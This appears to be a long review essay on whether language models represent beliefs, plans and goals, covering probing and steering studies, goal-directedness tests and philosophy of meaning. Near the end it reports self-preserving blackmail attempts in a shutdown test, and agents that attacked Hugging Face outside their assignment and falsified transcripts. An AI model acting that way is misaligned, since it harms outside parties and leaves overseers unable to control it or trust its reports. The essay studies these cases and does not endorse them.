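In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas explains why a program that only predicts words should learn about goals. People write to achieve something. Andreas describes a writer as having beliefs and desires, forming an intention to communicate something, and then producing the text. A language model in training receives only the text, but the early words are evidence about the writer, which helps the model predict the later words. For example, someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a good prediction takes this into account.

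He demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed the statements in set A, a third believed those in set B, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Suppose that the sets are equally large and don't overlap. Before reading an article, a model should give a 50% chance that the next statement comes from A. After three statements from A, the author can't be someone who believes only B, and

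P(author believes only A) = 1 / (1 + (1/2)³) = 8/9

The chance that the fourth statement also comes from A is then 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2), or about 94%. A model that ignored the author would still predict 50%.

Andreas trained a small network (not a transformer) on the articles without telling it who wrote what. Partway through an article, a linear probe could identify the type of author from the network's vectors with 98% accuracy. The network also used this information to generate text, since it produced statements from A 89% of the time when he started it from the average vector for articles by A-believers.

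Andreas's evidence from real models is more mixed. Other researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, and a single unit in it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In a test of common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Both results fit his account, but a favourable tone is also a property of the text, and conspiracy theories establish a genre. A model could respond to either without representing what anybody wanted.

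Andreas doesn't conclude that a language model is an agent. The articles his encyclopedia network writes contradict each other, so the network as a whole has no beliefs, although it can imitate an author who has them. His argument applies most directly to models trained only to predict text. Developers train chat models further to write as one character, a helpful assistant, which gives them a more consistent author to imitate.

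### What a character believes

Dan's behaviour also depends on what he believes. If the family has come home early and he doesn't know it, he will still try the window. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of such beliefs in Mistral-7B, a small chat model. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version can end with either of two statements about the pitcher, which gives four combinations.

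| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True in the story | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head at the end of the text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether the character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

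The answer in the last column depends on both whether the text says "does not see" and which milk the statement names. If a head recorded those two facts separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. The best heads did better than that, so they probably carried some information about the combination. The margin may be small, though, and picking the best of many heads makes their accuracy look higher than it is.

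To test whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the heads' outputs in the direction that the probes associated with a false belief, then had the models answer questions about what the characters believed.

| Correct (%) | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
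| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Pushing Mistral's heads in random directions changed its scores by at most two points. The last column matters most, because a model that always chooses the outdated belief will score well on the stories in which the character missed the change. This seems to have happened to DeepSeek. The share of stories for which it got exactly one version right, mostly by giving the same answer to both, rose from 46% to 61%. For Mistral this share fell from 66% to 35%, so steering made its answers depend more on what the character had seen.

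Working out what is in a pitcher is part of following a story set in a café, and a model can do this without believing anything about the café. Zhu and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat a statement's truth in the story as the model's own belief.

### Looking up who knows what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps a model takes to answer such questions, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

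The mechanism resembles the markers that connect a thing with its box:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, so Carla is the second character and coffee the second drink (layers 20 to 34).
2. The vector for each drink picks up the markers of the character and container that go with it (layers 33 to 38).
3. At the end of the question, the markers for Carla and the cup lead the model to the marker "second drink" (present in layers 34 to 52).
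4. The model follows that marker to the word "coffee" (layers 52 to 56).

Activation patching supports the last two steps. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the vector at the end of that story's question into the model's run on the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so the vector already held the answer. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In those layers, the vector represented only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

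When the text adds that Carla can observe Bob, the model uses another lookup to connect her with what he did. Prakash and colleagues think this lookup retrieves Bob's marker, but they couldn't confirm it because their stories have only two characters.

Each of their tests used 80 examples that the model had already answered correctly, so the steps describe how it gets answers right. No one in these stories has a false belief, since Bob and Carla are either right about a drink or don't know what it is. The question about Carla's cup is therefore close to asking who put what where. Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism in the collection that includes Noor's story, in which characters can be mistaken.

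### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

A left-to-right model has access only to the words already in the text, but it can prepare a later word before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

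They had expected the model to improvise until the last word and only then look for something that rhymed. To find out, they trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation with 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features led to "rabbit" and then changed those features in the original model. The steps they found were:

1. The word "it" activates features for the sound that ends the first line.
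2. At the line break, these activate features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features make a comparison more likely, which helps to produce the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, they make "rabbit" itself more likely.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the line ended in "green". These changes affected the ending only when made at the line break.

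They repeated the test on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" to some runs and "green" to others, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began with a line about the moon's gentle light. With "rabbit" added, the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either they counted loosely or the feature represents the animal more than the word.

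Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether their tools had missed such features in the other poems or the model sometimes writes without planning. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. The couplet therefore shows that a model can plan a rhyme, but not how often models do so.

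Other studies suggest that this kind of planning is uncommon, or at least varies between models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models and could read the coming rhyme from the vectors at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But patching showed that only one of the models, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, relied on that information. *What's the plan?* reports that steering could change the rhyme in many models. These findings can both be true, because strong steering may make a model produce a word through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

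*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test, in which the same representation must cause both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

### How much a planned rhyme resembles a goal

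Planning a rhyme resembles pursuing a goal in an important way. "Like" is a good choice partly because it leads to the planned rhyme, much as a commuter turns left because that is the way to the office. Such a model therefore doesn't choose each word only by how well it fits the words before it.

The model's responses to interventions weaken the case for calling this a goal. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit", which also rhymes. This looks like goal pursuit, although the model didn't have to search for "habit", which was already active as an alternative. But when the researchers added "rabbit" after a line ending in "light", the model wrote towards "rabbit" and lost the rhyme. A system firmly pursuing a rhyme would have rejected the word. At least under an intervention that strong, the model wrote towards whichever word was active.

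A fairer test would put an obstacle in the text instead of changing the model's vectors. An experimenter could let the model plan to end a line with "rabbit", force it to continue with "His hunger was a powerful", and see whether it still found a way to end with "rabbit", switched to "habit", or gave up the rhyme.

Planning a couplet differs from pursuing a goal in two further ways. While the model writes, it receives its own words as input but no feedback from the world, such as whether a reader liked the poem. The plan also lasts only until the couplet is finished. After that, nothing in the model favours rabbits, and it will write about the moon just as readily in the next conversation.

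### Concepts held but not spoken

When a model plans a word ahead, it may only be preparing early to say it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues presented evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that newer Claude models also hold concepts for other purposes. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They refined the logit lens that Scott and colleagues used on ambiguous words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in a vector h would change the final vectors for that word and all later words, and averaged this over a thousand texts. The result is a matrix J, and the new lens is

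scores = softmax(W × rescaled(J × h))

where W is the matrix that turns a final vector into one score per word. Leaving out J gives back the logit lens. The words with the highest scores are those that the vector tends, across many texts, to make the model say sooner or later.

The method therefore finds vectors connected with saying a word, because that is what it looks for. The interesting question is whether the model also uses those vectors for anything else, and several experiments suggest that it does:

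- *Reasoning.* To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind worked on 70% of 50 such prompts.
- *Different questions about one thing.* The same change from "France" to "China" gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.
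- *Holding a thought while doing something else.* Told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model copied the sentence, and "orange" came top of the lens's list in many layers. Only in the last few layers did the list switch to the next piece of the copied text.

So the lens can also reveal words that the model is not about to say. It is less clear whether the model holds one concept for several uses at once. Each question about France came in a separate prompt, so the result shows that different operations can use the same vector, but not that they do so at the same time. More than half of the swaps also failed at normal strength. Some of these failures may have occurred because the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single unit in the model's vocabulary.

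Some uses of a concept bypass these vectors. When the model was asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, replacing the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these vectors to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a few items available to many processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on this comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The comparison has little bearing on goals, since a concept can be available to many processes without the system trying to bring it about.

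One experiment again used a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote about "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the one before it. But they made the replacement at every position, so unlike the test with "green", this doesn't show that the model chose the word at the line break.

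In another experiment, the model came closer to choosing based on results. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. It then instructed the model to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping the two sets of components reversed the choice. But the outcome was only a word in the prompt, and the model was never shown the result of its new choice.

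The lens also doesn't show whose aim a word refers to. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and learned that he or she planned to shut it down. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "survival" and "threat". These words could come from a plan to blackmail the executive, but a reader with no such plan could also think of them while following the story. The researchers had to look at the model's actions to find out what it would do, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When they removed components such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

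### Three ways a future can matter

A model's text can lead toward a later event for three reasons, and each needs a different test. A character may want the event, the model may have planned a word ahead, or the system may be selecting actions that bring the event about.

| What is in the future | Example | What a researcher changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal described in the text | Dan wants to get into the house | The reason he is there | The model predicts different behaviour from Dan |
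| A word that shapes the present one | "Rabbit" at the end of the line | The planned word | The words leading up to it change |
| An outcome for which a system selects actions | The key ends up in Box A | The route that usually works | The system finds another route to the same outcome |

Only the last of these is goal-directedness. Whether it amounts to wanting the outcome depends on what a desire is, which philosophers dispute. Researchers need this test even when they decode a plan from a model that is acting, because the model may represent a plan without following it.

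However, a goal described in text can become one that a system pursues. If a model writes what someone trying to open a door would do next, it produces a story. If a program carries out each step on a real door and returns the result to the model, the same prediction selects actions, and the model can try the window when the door won't open.

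## Language models acting towards a goal in a grid and with blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks. A model might build a low tower because it can't judge heights well, or because it can but doesn't make the effort. Only the second would be a lack of goal-directedness. To separate them, Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what its own abilities, measured separately, would have allowed:

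goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (attainable performance − random performance)

Random performance is the average result of choosing actions at random. Attainable performance is the best average result that the model's measured abilities allow, which may be well below perfect.

Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower 14 cm tall on average, and a model could average 18 cm if it fully used its abilities. If its towers actually average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75, meaning it achieved three quarters of the improvement over chance that it could have made.

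A score of 1 means the model used its full ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model could do. If a second model measures so badly that it could average only 16 cm, it scores 1 for reaching that average, even though its towers are lower than the first model's. The score becomes unreliable when ability makes little difference to the result. If the attainable height were 14.5 cm, only half a centimetre would separate a score of 0 from a score of 1.

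### Measuring the blocks

The blocks existed only in text. A program described them, the model wrote a command to measure, lift or stack one, and the program returned the result. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, but every reading contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block this is 0.8 cm, and averaging n readings reduces it to 0.8/√n cm, which is 0.4 cm after four readings and 0.2 cm after sixteen. The model was told that readings were noisy and that it could repeat them to improve its estimate, with no limit on the number.

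To find the attainable height, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that measured blocks just as accurately while building a tower. Each simulation added errors drawn from the record to the true heights of a set of blocks, picked the two tallest blocks by these estimates, and calculated the true height of their tower. The attainable height was the average over 10,000 simulations.

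They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks. Most used less than their full ability. Every model took fewer readings per block when it had to build something than when it only had to find a height. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take several readings of each block, but built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness when they had to measure, but the gap was small enough that it could have been chance.

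Another task gave the models the blocks' heights and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages equally often, so they had to notice and correct errors. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified. When they had to work out the arrangement themselves, they did no better than the other models, which lowered their scores.

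The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. A further test supports this. The models had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed once it reached a certain height, and could then give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more.

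### Other explanations for the missing effort

Models often do worse as a text gets longer, and building a tower takes more text than measuring a block. To test whether length explained the worse performance on the full task, Everitt and colleagues kept the whole task in one long conversation but gave it to the Gemini models as separate assignments to measure each block in turn and then build the tower. The models usually did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, so length alone can't explain the lost performance. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the main exception.

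A model might also fail to see which steps a task requires. This rarely seems to have happened with measuring, since the models' transcripts nearly always included a plan to measure before building. In the tasks with two towers, however, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one.

Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and lower ones when told its answer was unimportant, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

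A model may score low because another aim competes with the one in the prompt. This explanation most affects how to read the scores. Developers often train chat models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking sixteen readings of every block. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that the model has no goals.

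The method also assumes that models perform as well as they can on the short tasks. If a model takes too few readings even when measuring is its only task, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score.

The eight models are several generations old, so their scores can't be carried over to current models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared more recent agents and found that success depended more on the model than on the prompting strategy or the design of the surrounding program. This is consistent with the small effect of encouragement, but the study measured success, not how much of its ability a model uses. According to the paper, scoring only the final result can also be misleading, because an agent can take a forbidden step and still reach its goal.

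All of these tests give the model a goal. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent invent its own tasks. The agent could solve them and reuse what it had stored from earlier runs, but it tended to propose the same tasks again, and small changes to the prompt affected what it did. Nachkov and colleagues only observed the agent without scoring it, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the block tests.

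### Finding a route through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes of the model's vectors. The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained a grid of symbols that marked walls, open cells, the agent's position and the goal, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing, chose a move (up, down, left or right), and received the updated grid.

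The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, and from open floors to mazes. Because the whole grid was visible, the researchers could compute the shortest routes and check whether each move was on one. The share of moves on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

To see whether the agent depended on particular layouts, Arghal and colleagues rotated the grids, reflected them, exchanged rows with columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected its performance across 300 pairs of grids. An agent that favoured moving right, for example, should have done worse on some of the altered grids. But the agent's usual method still works after all these changes, so they are a weaker test of goal pursuit than blocking its path.

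In one set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key before it could get through a locked door to the goal. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The prompt explained that a key opens doors and that the agent must collect it first, but the agent still had to recognise when this rule applied and make a trip that was useful only for opening the door.

The agent did much worse in early trials, when it could see only nearby cells. It walked into walls, retraced its path and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues dropped these trials because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability or weren't pursuing the goal. Everitt and colleagues' formula is meant to distinguish the two, but using it would require separate tests of the abilities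 involved, such as remembering which corridors are closed.

### A key with nothing to open

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key in place, so the best policy was to ignore the key.

| Result (%) | Key needed for a door | Key but no door |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100 | 98.9 |
| Optimal moves | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Runs in which the agent picked up the key | 100 | 17.0 |
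| Non-optimal moves that went towards the key | – | 75.0 |

The 75% describes only the non-optimal moves, which were fewer than 3% of the total. Chance alone would also produce a fairly high figure, because on an open floor about half of all possible moves bring the agent closer to any given cell. If the key lay on the far side of the agent from the goal, nearly every wrong move would count as a move towards the key. Running the same grids without a key would have shown how much of the 75% was due to the key. The pickup rate is stronger evidence, because an agent that makes so few mistakes would seldom step on an out-of-the-way cell by accident.

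A third set of grids did include such a comparison. Each grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed over a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would do so in about half. This shows that the key attracted the agent, but not that the agent pursued the goal any less, since the route with the key was no longer than the other. The agent reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% of runs against 75.5%), but with about a hundred runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

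Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competes with associations that the model learned in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. If they are right, the same association that helps the model interpret the word "key" makes its moves worse. Knowing that keys open doors, and that players collect them, is part of understanding the word. It also helps a model predict text, because in most written accounts of games, a player who finds a key picks it up. But an agent that has to reach a goal in the fewest steps, on a grid with no door, should ignore the key.

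Continuing the text in the most typical way usually leads to the same action as choosing moves for their outcome. Both lead to the key when the door is in place, but only typical continuation does when the door is absent. In runs without the door, the agent went past the key 83% of the time, so it mostly chose moves for their outcome, with some influence from what people usually do with keys.

The prompt may cause that influence. It says that the key can unlock doors and stresses that the agent must pick it up before opening one, and the researchers appear to have used the same wording for grids without a door. The model may have been misapplying these instructions rather than following a habit learned from games. Replacing "key" with an invented word while keeping the description would help distinguish these explanations. If the invented object attracted the agent just as strongly, the usual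 associations of "key" couldn't be the reason.

### The map inside the model

To find out what the model had encoded about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on its vectors at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. The probe took these vectors and the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as wall, open floor, goal or agent. Repeating this for every cell produced a map of the grid.

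The map was about 75% correct before the model reasoned and about 60% correct afterwards. It was blurred and often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal. But the probe's top prediction for the goal was on average less than two cells away from the actual goal, even on the largest grids.

Some of the 75% may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. A linear probe reached only 39%, so the result depends on a larger probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, about the size of the one that Hewitt and Liang found could memorise random labels. The larger probe couldn't memorise grids it had never seen, but it could learn what the grids have in common. For example, the outer edge is always wall, which accounts for 40 of the 121 cells in an 11 × 11 grid. A probe given only the coordinates could get those cells right, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how well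 such a probe would do. This objection doesn't apply to the goal, because the probe couldn't have learned its position from regularities in the walls.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's vectors away from the map and towards the next move. Results from another probe, trained to predict the agent's next ten moves, fit this account. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. However, by then the model had usually settled on a move in writing, so we should expect the vectors to reflect it. The model could also still use the map, even though the probe recovered it less accurately after the reasoning. The grid was still in the prompt, and the model could look up a position when it needed one, as models seem to do with the contents of boxes.

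The evidence for longer plans is weaker. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often continue in a straight line. If the agent repeated its last direction 65% of the time, a probe that predicted only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and then repeated it would get all five right about 7.4% of the time (0.415 × 0.65⁴).

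### Do the moves follow the decoded map?

An agent that pursues its goal well can still make wrong moves if its map is faulty. Arghal and colleagues therefore also scored the agent's moves against the shortest routes on the decoded map, where an average of 82.5% were optimal. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, and the researchers attribute many of the agent's mistakes to its unclear picture of the grid.

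The agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87%. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. If the decoded map had guided the agent, its moves should have fitted that map better than the real grid, so these figures don't show that the agent steered by it. More likely, the probe recovered a rough copy of the information that the model was using.

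Arghal and colleagues give a similar reason. They had reduced each blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the agent, which discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. Some of this gain is automatic, because each extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as correct.

They also used activation patching to test whether the model used the information the probe had decoded. They moved the goal or the agent to a different cell so that no move was right for both versions of the grid, then copied vectors from the model's run on one version into its run on the other. Copying vectors at every layer at once changed the model's move, but copying them at a single layer never did in 456 attempts.

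The 456 failures are weak evidence that the model ignores the decoded information. As in the swap between "river bank" and "savings bank", the model can still draw on the original text elsewhere in the run. The successes are also hard to interpret, because replacing the vectors of the grid's symbols at every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. A success shows that the model's move depends on the grid, but not which vectors determine the move.

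### Locating the goal and going there

Decoding the goal's position with a probe shows that the model represents the meaning of part of its prompt, but it doesn't show that the model is pursuing the goal. If the prompt had instructed the agent to stay as far from the goal as possible, the model would still have to compute the goal's position, and the probe would probably find it just as well. A model prompted only to describe the grid would need the same information.

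Only the agent's behaviour under changed conditions can show whether it is pursuing a goal. It went to fetch the key when a door blocked its way and usually left the key alone when there was no door, so its route depended on what would get it to the goal. Adding a wall across its route after it had set out, or making the key open a door that led nowhere, would test this further.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in tests of reasoning about other people's minds. Describing what someone believes is different from taking that belief into account when acting, and the survey argues that taking it into account matters more for agents.

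In the grid experiments, the prompt for each move contained the instructions and the current grid, apparently without a record of earlier moves. The goal lasted from one move to the next because the surrounding program repeated it in each prompt. It is therefore safer to attribute the goal-directedness to the whole agent, meaning the model together with the program that runs it, than to the model alone. When a model plans a rhyme, by contrast, the plan lasts within the model's own processing, but only for a line.

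### Several goals that fit the same behaviour

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their main example is a mouse that walks through a maze towards some cheese. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or something yellow, and it would take the same path in each case. If every path leads to the same place, as when a black hole swallows the whole maze, a mouse that wants to get there behaves like one that wanders at random.

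Everitt and colleagues' formula handles the black hole sensibly. The random and attainable results are equal, so the score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and the experiment provides no information. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring ability separately could, in theory, handle such cases.

The mouse's possible goals are a harder problem. An experimenter can distinguish between any two of them, for example by replacing the cheese with yellow soap, but there will always be others that the experiment didn't distinguish. Behaviour can therefore narrow down a goal without identifying it completely. This matters less for a modest claim, such as the claim that an agent chooses moves that take it to the marked cell on grids like these. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

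They are equally doubtful about finding goals inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. Networks can evidently solve the same task in many different ways. This result has little bearing on Arghal and colleagues' probes, which read one model's vectors as it worked rather than comparing the weights of many models. It is more relevant to attempts to build a general detector of goal-directedness, such as Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), though their classifier also read activations. They define goal-directedness by how much more likely a pattern of behaviour is to result from pursuing a randomly chosen reward than from a less goal-directed process, such as acting at random. This definition doesn't require naming the goal in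 advance.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that we cannot always predict an agent's future choices from its behaviour, even if we know its goal and it pursues that goal perfectly. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works on ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain value. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the doctors have observed, but they give opposite predictions for the new patients.

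| Expected good outcomes (%) | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on either internal model | 40 | 60 |
| Patients on the second drug, on the first internal model | 20 | 80 |
| Patients on the second drug, on the other internal model | 80 | 40 |

With either internal model, the system chooses treatment B for ordinary patients. For the new patients, it will choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the other, and watching it treat ordinary patients can't reveal which model it has. Bellot and colleagues also show that observers can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new condition was already common among the cases they observed. In this example, 40% of ordinary patients already have the blood pressure in question, which isn't enough to rule out either treatment.

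In the grid, an agent that fetches keys because they open doors behaves the same as one that always fetches keys, as long as there is a locked door. We can tell them apart only by removing the door.

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence of pursuit on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, which was outside their assignment. Over several days they divided up the work and changed approach when they believed that earlier ones would fail, which is strong evidence of sustained pursuit. Their motives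 are less certain. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scoring program worked, not by stealing answers. The agents also wrongly believed that the program would check how they had obtained their results, and some of their persistence makes sense only in light of that mistake. METR could read the agents' written reasoning, but agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and there was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. Much of the behaviour would be consistent with trying to get a passing score, to finish the assigned task by any means, or to help the other agents. To distinguish these aims, investigators would need to run the same models again with one condition changed, such as giving them a task that they could solve honestly. According to The Decoder's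 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to have enough access to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

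## Whether understanding language requires goals of one's own

BERT fills in a blank without trying to achieve anything, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal for days. Experiments can distinguish such systems, but they can't settle whether filling in blanks, however well, counts as understanding, because that depends on what understanding is. Some linguists and philosophers hold that words have meaning only because speakers use them to communicate, or that saying a system understands also implies that it has aims. Others think that understanding a sentence and wanting something are separate capacities.

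### The octopus and the catapult

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that predicting text can't produce understanding. Their 2020 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of an utterance connects its words with what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
2. Text contains only the words.
3. A model trained only to predict text has nothing else to learn from.
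4. So such a model can't learn what words mean.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, connect this with an older problem from Stevan Harnad. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language finds only words defined by other words, and never learns what things the words refer to.

Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that listens in as two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus has never seen a tree, but it learns how people use the word "tree" and can imitate their small talk. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and tells the other about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works.

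Premise 1 is about writers' intentions, so the argument requires a reader to have some way of working out what writers mean, but not to have goals. Premise 2 is true but omits that words are also evidence of whatever caused someone to write them, including the writer's aims. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about microscopic causes. They cite an experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on symbols produced by an artificial process with hidden states. The transformers learned, from the symbols alone, to encode the probability of each hidden state in their vectors. The world behind human writing is far more complicated, so the experiment shows only that such inference is possible.

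The octopus has also learned only from overhearing two people, while a language model has trained on text about levers, ropes and sieges, and can connect a new description of a catapult with all of that. Many current models also train on images, so an argument about text alone wouldn't apply to them. Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim to know whether the octopus represents the catapult.

Bender and Koller could answer that a million books about catapults still contain only words. Two groups of philosophers and scientists accept this but deny that understanding requires direct contact with catapults.

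### Meaning from relations, or from a word's history

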